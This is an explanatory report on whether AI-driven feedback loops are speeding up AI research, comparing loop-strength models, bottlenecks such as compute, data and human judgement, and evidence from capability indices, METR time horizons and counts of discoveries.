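Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrived at almost the same threshold from the mathematics of stability. Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, asks what happens to a small extra gain in AI's research ability as it passes through successive development cycles. It may grow or die out, much as an outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person. His reproduction number is

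*R* = χ × *a* ÷ σ.

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if there were no obstacles. χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system after review, testing and training. The divisor σ (sigma) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. An extra gain grows from cycle to cycle if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if *R* is below 1.

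This quantity is essentially the loop strength in different symbols. On a logarithmic scale of efficiency, σ corresponds to 1 − *s*, and χ × *a* corresponds to *q* × *u* × *c*. Dividing χ × *a* by σ gives the three-term product of Cunningham and colleagues. Burtsev's version makes it easier to see how a company could have an AI that does brilliant research and still have a weak loop. If its staff can check and use only half of what the AI produces, χ is 0.5 and the loop is half as strong as it could be.

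Burtsev also accounts for the delay between an improvement and the better research it leads to. This delay doesn't change the threshold, but it limits how fast the loop can run. With *R* at 1.5 and a delay of six months, an extra gain can grow by at most half every six months, so it needs at least about ten months to double. More researchers and chips can bring a company closer to that limit but not past it. In Burtsev's simplest model, they don't change *R* either. A company can therefore progress very quickly with a weak loop, or have a loop just above the threshold and show no visible sign of it.

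He illustrates this with simulations in which *R* changes over time, rising as AI's contributions pass more smoothly into the next system and falling as the remaining improvements get harder. In one scenario, *R* starts at 0.75, climbs to just above 1 and soon drops back, but broadly human-level AI still arrives after about 13 years instead of the 24 it takes without feedback. In another, *R* never reaches 1, and human-level AI still arrives almost three years earlier than it would without feedback. So if *R* were measured at 0.6 today, it could still cross 1 later, and the feedback could have a substantial effect even if it never did.

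The dates mean little. Burtsev set the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys. He says no direct empirical estimates constrain the strength of the feedback or the rate at which progress gets harder, and he chose values for both that would produce clearly different outcomes.

One of his results bears on the calibration. A group of companies can pass the threshold even if none of them does so alone, because improvements spread between them through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. If two identical companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements, the number for the pair is 1.1, which is above the threshold. Even with good data, a study of a single company could miss this.

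### Naam's estimate and the case for an explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam gives a much lower estimate. He argued on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026 that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, well below Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.6. He still expects AI to keep improving very rapidly by the standards of other technologies, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

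Naam argues in part that using more AI doesn't yield proportionally more research. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, his October follow-up, notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase, the elasticity is only about 0.1. This may be too harsh a test, since experiments also need chips, and AI might help researchers choose better experiments as well as run more of them. But it shows how misleading a measure of AI activity can be as a guide to research output.

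The gap between 0.6 and Naam's range is smaller than it looks. The main calibration falls to 0.2 if labour counts as a third of research effort, or if a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers. Both changes concern how much of today's research effort AI supplies, and neither requires a different theory of the loop.

Full automation would change that share completely. Eth and Davidson examine this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought in 2025. In their illustrative model, more efficient AI lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. If doubling efficiency doubles the research effort, *u* × *c* equals 1, and the loop strength is the return to research.

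Davidson had already used this return as his test. *the ai explosion might never happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his definition, in which *r* is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. With a fixed stock of chips, the threshold is again 1. His later work with Tom Houlden also starts from full automation, so their forecasts cover a different situation than the 2026 calibration does.

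Cunningham and colleagues' return of exactly 1 would put a fully automated company on the boundary between progress that keeps accelerating and progress that fades. The return is 2.1 if efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is enough to keep progress accelerating, but only 0.8 if efficiency grows 2.5-fold. So two people could agree on the return to research even if one finds a loop strength of 0.6 today and the other predicts an explosion after full automation. They could disagree only about how much of the work AI will take over.

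Their calculations share an assumption that past data can't confirm. The historical return to research comes almost entirely from a period when humans did the work. To apply it to AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that all research inputs build on existing discoveries in the same way, so added research effort has the same effect whether it comes from people or machines. Naam doubts this. In the experiments he reviews, the gains from adding AI agents to a hard problem shrink very quickly, perhaps because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas.

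The disagreement matters more as the number of agents grows. Suppose a company goes from a thousand AI research agents to a million. If output rises in proportion, as in Eth and Davidson's model, the company makes improvements a thousand times as fast. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others assumes that each doubling of effective research labour raises the rate of improvement about 2.6-fold, so the rate would rise nearly 14,000-fold. If output grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, the rate only doubles.

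Naam admits that the experiments are few and imperfect. They also mainly test whether a group of agents can solve harder problems, whereas a company can give its agents thousands of separate problems. He accepts that output can rise in proportion to the number of agents when the jobs are independent. Which of these figures is closest may depend on how far AI research can be divided into such jobs.

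## What could weaken or strengthen the loop

The loop weakens when research comes to depend on something AI can't supply, and strengthens when AI becomes able to supply it. Much of the disagreement between people who expect runaway progress and people who expect it to fade is about these bottlenecks. The most disputed is the compute needed for experiments.

### Experimental compute

A new training method is of little use until someone has tested it, and testing requires chips. If the supply of chips stays the same, how much additional AI researchers could achieve depends on how far careful thinking can replace testing.

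Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if neither is much use alone. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for perfect complements, such as left and right shoes, and rises as the inputs become easier to substitute for each other. The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows while compute stays fixed. Effort starts at 1, and the two inputs have equal weight.

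| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips can raise research effort only up to a limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that acceleration then can't sustain itself without more chips unless past discoveries alone would sustain it, which they find fairly implausible.

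They tried to estimate the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over those years. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying far more compute per employee, while one that can't should keep the ratio about the same. The companies' compute per employee rose steeply, and the 27 yearly observations gave an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes.

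Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that an experiment is informative only if it is nearly as large as the company's biggest training run. In that case, the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, and the price of one has risen faster than wages because models have grown so much. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

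The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate contains almost no information about how companies vary that number. The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements.

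The later debate is mostly about how large an experiment has to be. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research could improve the extrapolation. More efficient algorithms may help less than expected. They reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but they also improve the frontier model by the same factor, so a near-frontier experiment still takes the same share of the chips.

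If experimental compute were the bottleneck, it would take up a growing share of research budgets as AI labour got cheaper, and extra agents would add few confirmed improvements. METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic in its November 2026 study and found none. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct test in which research teams are given random amounts of labour and compute. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, labour and compute are complements.

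### Human judgement

The earlier example, in which people do 5 per cent of the work and the speed-up is capped at 20-fold, assumes that no task can substitute for another. If tasks can substitute for each other even a little, the cap is much higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks. In that model, the same 5 per cent caps research at about 2,200 times its original rate.

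Research gets near that cap only with an almost unlimited supply of AI labour. Tadepalli therefore derives two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed supply of chips. AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and the compute it needs per task must fall quickly enough. Without that fall in compute per task, a company just spreads the same chips over more tasks.

To estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli combined the growth of METR's time horizon with the range of task lengths in METR's test suite. Each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needed people. By this estimate, automation is proceeding about three and a half times as fast as the first condition requires, while running costs are falling only just fast enough to meet the second. Both estimates are very uncertain. Both conditions held in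 49 per cent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. The more robust result is that running costs were the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of simulations.

This is some evidence against a human bottleneck, but it is weak evidence about taste, because METR's tasks are software and research problems that somebody has already specified. Deciding which idea deserves a month of a company's chips is different work, and AI may not get better at it just because it can handle longer tasks. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on the technologik blog, adds that bureaucracy may also need human time. It grants that AI might find ways of working that avoid such steps, but predicts that companies will need years to adopt them.

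A human bottleneck should be visible inside a company. Projects would spend more of their time waiting for decisions, and the share of work that only people can do would stop shrinking.

### Data

Models learn from text, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a model that is better than they are. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

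AI has already relieved part of this shortage. Developers used to depend on people to write high-quality answers for post-training. Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 7* of his post-training course that model-written answers became good enough to replace human ones only once models reached GPT-4's standard. In mathematics and coding, reinforcement learning with automatic checks also reduces the need for human examples.

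Answers are harder to check in biology, because someone often has to run a slow and noisy experiment. A data bottleneck would therefore probably slow progress in fields like biology first, while progress continued in fields where computers can check the answers. Companies would also spend more on data from human experts.

### Training compute

Some methods give large gains only in large training runs. One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which gives relatively small gains at low compute.

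Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two formulas. In the usual one, capability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising quality to 1,000 raises capability to 10,000. In their extreme alternative, any quality above the level of compute goes to waste:

capability = min(quality, compute) × compute

Now raising quality from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until the company gets more chips.

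If the second formula is closer to the truth, historical data overstate what better algorithms can do on a fixed set of chips, because algorithms and compute improved together. Chan and colleagues raise this problem with the estimates behind one of their most dramatic results, that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if returns to research stayed at historical levels and no other bottleneck emerged.

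However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. With a fixed stock of chips, people or AI systems would have reason to look for methods that work well at the scale they can afford, as university labs already do to some extent. Companies could learn more by measuring the gain from each new method at several scales. Outsiders might have to wait for chip purchases to slow and then see whether algorithmic progress slows too.

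Some large training runs also currently take three months or more. A company can avoid part of the wait by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much this can improve a model.

### The cost of checking results

AI can propose improvements much faster than anyone can confirm them. Timing a program is enough to show whether it runs faster, but confirming that a new model design is better may take an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up this kind of work less.

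But AI progress can stall even when results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. They seem to have used up the easy improvements, even though each result was easy to measure. The agents' results come from a single run, and a more capable model might find improvements that these agents couldn't.

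If checking is the bottleneck, unreviewed AI work should pile up. A company might also see more promising results from small tests, but a smaller fraction of them would hold up in larger tests.

### Growth spurts

AI is likely to improve some parts of model training much more than others, and the parts it improves least then limit overall progress. An acceleration can therefore turn out to be temporary. In the simplest case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, training requires two processes, the total compute is the sum of what each one uses, and AI improves only one of them.

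Suppose the improvable process uses 90 units of compute and the other uses 10. Suppose also that each 1 per cent gain in overall efficiency lets AI improve the first process 2 per cent faster, and that its improvements don't otherwise get easier or harder to find in absolute terms. The last column shows how fast overall efficiency is growing relative to its initial growth rate.

| Cost of the process AI improves | Cost of the other process | Total cost | Pace of overall progress |
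|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 45 | 10 | 55 | 1.5 |
| 22.5 | 10 | 32.5 | 1.8 |
| 11.3 | 10 | 21.3 | 1.6 |
| 5.6 | 10 | 15.6 | 1.0 |
| 2.8 | 10 | 12.8 | 0.5 |

The pace nearly doubles, then falls to half its starting level. Total cost can never drop below 10, so even perfecting the first process would cut the cost of training only by a factor of ten. A company in the third row could truthfully report two consecutive speedups shortly before its progress began to slow.

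Improvements to one part of training can also reach a limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50 per cent of what the hardware allows, AI can at most double its efficiency. Progress could continue if AI learned to improve other parts of training too. To tell a temporary speed-up from a lasting one, analysts would need to know which parts are improving and how much of the remaining cost comes from the others.

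### Acceleration on easily checked tasks

An acceleration can also be lasting but narrow. To sustain it, AI has to get better at AI research, but not necessarily at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve quickly at coding, mathematics and other work that can be checked easily and reliably, while remaining weak at messier jobs.

Naam points to a similar gap within AI research. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80 per cent of coding tasks that take people three hours. In the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models achieved the same success rate on the company's real research tasks, without human help, only when the tasks were roughly 15 minutes long. Naam admits that the tasks and the models differ, so the numbers don't measure the size of the gap, but they suggest that success on tidy test problems is a poor guide to success in real research.

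The divide might not last, because an AI that is excellent only at optimising training could discover, say, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in many other fields. But *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that current systems are especially strong at extending an existing approach when feedback is plentiful, and expresses less confidence that they can invent a new one. If acceleration stayed narrow, the gap between scores on automatically graded tests and performance on real jobs would keep widening.

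### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, draws on several of these bottlenecks in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development, but he expects friction to use up much of the gain and progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

Lambert thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the rest of the model. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design, was heavily hyped during his doctorate but never changed his job.

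Lambert also expects each additional agent to help less. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four at once, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He shares the worry that similar models have similar ideas, and he thinks the intuition of a few top researchers will still limit progress. He also doubts that company leaders will hand billions of dollars of compute to AI systems working alone, though he considers this a smaller obstacle.

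Friction can weaken the loop without stopping it from sustaining itself. A loop with a strength of 1.5 would still be above the threshold after losing a quarter of that strength, but not after losing half. Lambert gives good reasons to expect friction to weaken the loop but doesn't measure how much. His forecast is also hard to test without a specified scale, because a straight line on the ECI counts as exponential growth if each point multiplies capability by the same factor.

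Evidence since he wrote in March 2026 somewhat weakens the claim about supervision. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. That suggests people can hand over larger pieces of work instead of thinking up hundreds of small ones, but it doesn't show that the best researchers' intuition is no longer the limit.

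### The economic loop

The compute bottlenecks could ease if revenue from better models paid for more chips. So far, we have treated the supply of chips as fixed or as determined outside the loop.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies this economic loop together with the technological ones, in which progress in one research sector helps the others. The authors find that growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither kind is strong enough alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if automation advances fast enough.

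Cunningham and colleagues apply the same idea to a single company. Leaving out data and the chips used for research, their condition becomes

loop strength + (response of revenue to capability × response of capability to training compute) > 1.

With their rough values of 0.6 for loop strength and 6.5 for the response to training compute, the economic loop has to contribute 0.4. Each extra ECI point would therefore have to raise revenue by about 6 per cent. The industry's revenue has roughly tripled each year, but the formula counts only the growth caused by better models, and companies also earn more by finding new customers for the models they already have. The formula also assumes that a company adds training compute at a rate proportional to its revenue.

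The loop is slow because chips and data centres take years to build, while a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately. Construction can also meet local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled after such opposition in the first three months of 2026. But a slow loop can still be strong. Forethought estimated that, once AI research is automated, the software loop has about a 50 per cent chance of being able to sustain acceleration by itself, compared with about 65 per cent for the loop through better chip technology and 80 per cent for the loop through producing more chips.

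This loop is also hard to distinguish from ordinary investment. Investors, who still fund most of the spending, pay for chips now because they expect revenue later. A purchase might be a response to the latest model, or it might have happened anyway because financing was cheap or a rival was expanding. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warning that a company that buys compute for tenfold growth and gets fivefold growth could go bankrupt. Analysts could begin to separate the loop from ordinary investment by tracking how much of each company's new compute its own revenue paid for, and whether its purchases rose before or after its models improved.

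## Measuring whether AI progress is speeding up

To tell whether AI is driving faster progress, it helps to know first whether progress is getting faster. Outsiders can check this against four kinds of public record: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, estimates of algorithmic efficiency, and counts of discoveries. Together they show a clear speed-up in 2024, then a fairly steady pace until a surge in 2026 that is sharpest in the discovery of software vulnerabilities.

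### How the ECI works

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI to get round this. Besides a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, they estimate a slope, which measures how steeply scores on the benchmark rise. The expected score is

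score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, models that are one, two and three units better score 73, 88 and 95 per cent. The steps in capability are equal but the gains in score shrink, so progress on any one test seems to slow as models approach full marks. Combining easy and hard tests avoids this, as long as some tests are still hard for the best models.

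Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Other models' scores can change when new test results come in. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI had Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. The margins of error are also wide. The 90 per cent confidence interval for Claude Fable 5, the top model in the September data, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to about five months of progress at the current pace.

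If the regression used earlier to estimate loop strength is right, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. A gain of 15 points a year therefore means 3.3 doublings, or roughly tenfold growth in effective compute every year. This means a straight line on the ECI represents exponential growth. If research sped up until effective compute grew 100-fold a year, the index would gain 30 points a year. Compounding would make the line steeper over time.

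METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a case in which effective compute grows as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If the 4.5-point rule held throughout, the index would rise three times as fast as it did in those six years.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change in how fast the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose between December 2021 and December 2025, a period in which 17 models set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that meet, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the meeting point. The best fit put the change on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

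The 90 per cent interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and it could have begun at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. But Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizon accelerated by 40 per cent, starting in October 2024, which makes it less likely that the speed-up is a fluke.

Progress could also have followed a smoother curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight shapes, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It fitted each shape to the early data and checked how well that shape predicted the following six months. It did this for the ECI, the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools.

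On the first three measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, so the result doesn't rule out compounding. WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

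The separate lines may also explain why the first analysis dated the bend so early. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend and just outside the estimate's 90 per cent interval. The first analysis required the two lines to meet, so if reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a faster trend, the fitted line had to steepen before the jump.

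Epoch AI updated its analysis with data from 1 September 2026 and found that the record has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. There is no sign of a second change in pace within that period. The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### The time horizon and its ceiling

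METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, METR's updated data show the horizon doubling about every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about every three months for those released in 2025 alone. These doubling times correspond to growth of 3.3-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold a year.

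Those three numbers may not show a continuing acceleration, because shorter windows contain fewer models and the estimate for each model is rough. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to more than 20 hours. The ends of that interval are three and a half doublings apart, which is 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

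The success rate used to measure a model's horizon can also affect whether the model appears to be above the trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* places Claude Opus 4.6's horizon slightly above the trend at a 50 per cent success rate, but on or slightly below it at 80 per cent.

The best models then became too capable for the test to measure reliably. Globaia reports that METR's longest horizon was roughly 17 hours in April 2026, and that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but Todd reports that the longest task in the suite takes only 30 hours. The 50 per cent series can therefore neither show nor rule out an acceleration since the spring of 2026. Nathan Witkin objects more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark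 was never designed well enough to serve as a bellwether for AI.

The 80 per cent horizon still has room to rise. Todd proposed using it to test whether Claude Mythos Preview was as far ahead of its predecessors as it appeared on Anthropic's own capability index. If it was, he reasoned, its 80 per cent horizon should be about six hours. METR estimated three hours, which is less than that but still about three times the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier.

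The time horizon and the ECI roughly agree on the pace of progress. Naam quotes a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. With the ECI rising 15 points a year, the horizon should double every four months, as it did for models from 2024 and 2025.

Naam also used this rule to estimate 80 per cent horizons of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model that is missing from Epoch AI's September data. These estimates imply that GPT-6 Astra scored about seven ECI points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, or roughly 168. That is within the range of 162 to 171 that Epoch AI's trend predicts for the record in early September, so even this large step doesn't show a new acceleration. The September data also predates GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and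 Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The ECI and the time horizon both rise when companies buy more training compute. Algorithmic efficiency should be a better guide to the feedback loop because it excludes gains from added compute. Ho and colleagues estimated it by comparing the capability of leading models with the compute used to train them. They attributed to better software any gains that extra compute couldn't explain, and concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

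With this method, any error in the compute figures becomes an error in the efficiency estimate. Suppose efficiency triples in a year, but analysts think the latest model used half as much compute as it really did. They will attribute the missing factor of two to better algorithms and report a sixfold gain, which would look like a sharp acceleration.

Errors of this size are likely. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute is ten times the low end, and Epoch has much less compute data for closed models than for open ones, especially among recent models. Efficiency estimates are useful as averages over several years, but they can't show whether progress was faster this year than last.

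### Counting discoveries

Another approach is to count discoveries by people and machines instead of using tests. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush did this for METR in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). They plotted every public series they could find on software vulnerabilities, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. They counted discoveries whether or not AI was credited, so the totals include people working with AI as well as AI working alone. AI agents collected and analysed the data. Cunningham and Rush checked the results but warn that mistakes probably remain.

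The sharpest acceleration was in vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers could use to break into a system.

| Software | Vulnerabilities reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Share of 2026 reports credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data over the internet) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 42 per cent |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 46 per cent |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 11 per cent |
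| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 1.3 per cent |

Many of the newly found flaws are minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 were low severity, and more severe categories generally grew more slowly. The security company VulnCheck found that reported vulnerabilities rose by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been used in attacks rose by only 10 per cent. However, attackers may not exploit a flaw until months or years after its discovery. The surge may also reflect heavy spending on the search. Anthropic alone has promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws with Claude Mythos Preview.

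METR thinks mathematics has probably accelerated too, but that is harder to establish. Mathematicians submitted 743 papers on combinatorics to the main preprint server in July 2026, compared with 377 in January. But more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers on the server did not seem to contain more results than before, and that output per author had grown mostly because papers had more co-authors.

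Lists of open problems are a better measure, because mathematicians chose the problems in advance. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems, or parts of problems, from such lists. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Stephen Smale put on his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

Another list, by Ben Green, has 100 problems. Mathematicians solved just under two of them a year from 2019 to 2025. Between December 2025 and August 2026, people and AI systems settled two more and half of another. At the old rate, the chance of three solutions in that time would be more than one in ten. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry shows no acceleration.

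METR examined seven series on algorithms, the most relevant kind for AI research, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI has received credit for five improvements, which account for a fairly small share of the total progress. An AI system set the latest acknowledged record in a similar contest for image recognition, cutting the time by about 23 per cent, but that isn't an outstanding gain by the contest's standards.

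METR finds the lack of acceleration surprising, because researchers reported in January 2026 that a simple AI system had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. One possible explanation is that AI companies make such discoveries internally and don't publish them. Another is that Anthropic limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier language models. Neither explanation works well for an open chess program, although people may have spent less money on applying AI to it. The lack of acceleration is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside AI companies, but it counts against the idea that AI is already transforming algorithm research everywhere. METR's *Notes* page listed no newer count of discoveries as of mid-November.

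### How long compounding could go unnoticed

Suppose the ECI has been rising by 15 points a year and one of two things happens. In the first case, AI tools double the pace to 30 points a year and it stays there. In the second, the pace starts at 15 points a year and keeps growing by 20 per cent a year. The table shows how far the index would be above the old trend in each case.

| Time since the change | Points above trend after a one-time doubling | Points above trend if the pace grows 20 per cent a year |
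|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 year | 15 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 30 | 6.2 |
| 3 years | 45 | 14.9 |

The compounding process takes three years to produce the gap that the one-time doubling produces in one year. A gap of 1.5 points is too small to notice because individual models vary by more than that. For June 2026, Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the next record runs from three points below the trend to five points above it, and the range widens for later dates. A one-time doubling would push a new record above that range after about five months. Compounding at 20 per cent a year would take more than two and a half years to do the same, if the range keeps widening at the same rate.

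Analysts can do better by looking at many models instead of waiting for one to leave the range. In simulations, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months. But they simulated a single sudden change, and they say real accelerations may be more gradual and need different methods. Gradual acceleration can also go unnoticed if analysts refit the trend line every few months, because each refit makes the line a little steeper and new models may never look far above it.

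### False alarms and missed alarms

The choice of scale can affect whether progress appears to be accelerating. METR's time horizon looks explosive on a chart of raw hours but not on a logarithmic scale, and nobody has shown that the logarithmic scale is the right one for capability. The essay *General capability* makes the same point about the ECI by comparing it to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. A slight bend in the trend could therefore come from how analysts built the scale, not from a change in the pace of progress.

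The time horizon trend might steepen even if research continues at the same pace. Todd reports that many people expect this because they think an AI with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks lasting weeks should also manage tasks lasting months. A reader replied that people don't work this way, because a junior programmer who can complete a multi-week task may still be unable to plan a large project.

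The measured change in pace also depends on the baseline. The speed-up in 2024 is 1.9-fold if the earlier trend includes models from 2021 and 2022. It is 2.3-fold if the trend starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, because the record barely moved for almost a year after that. Whether the recent pace looks steady also depends on the starting point. If the measurement starts with o1 in December 2024 instead of o1-mini three months earlier, the pace up to GPT-5 falls from 14.8 to 11.5 points a year, which makes the progress after GPT-5 look like an acceleration of 30 per cent.

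New training methods can speed up AI progress without any help from AI. The acceleration in 2024 roughly coincided with reasoning models, greater use of reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer. That acceleration is poor evidence for a feedback loop, since even in early 2025 studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster.

*METR Time Horizons* argues that the boost from reinforcement learning is temporary, because companies could scale it up very quickly only while it used a small part of their compute. It therefore predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. The ECI showed no slowdown up to June 2026, which could mean that the boost is lasting longer than expected or that something else is replacing it. If the fading boost reduced ECI growth by five points a year while AI's own contribution to research added five, the trend would stay straight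 and the feedback loop wouldn't be visible in it.

Companies also train their models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Progress didn't accelerate on WeirdML, which tests models under restrictions that recent training hasn't focused on. Automatic checks can also overstate how useful a model's work is. METR found in March 2026 that the people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in a popular coding benchmark.

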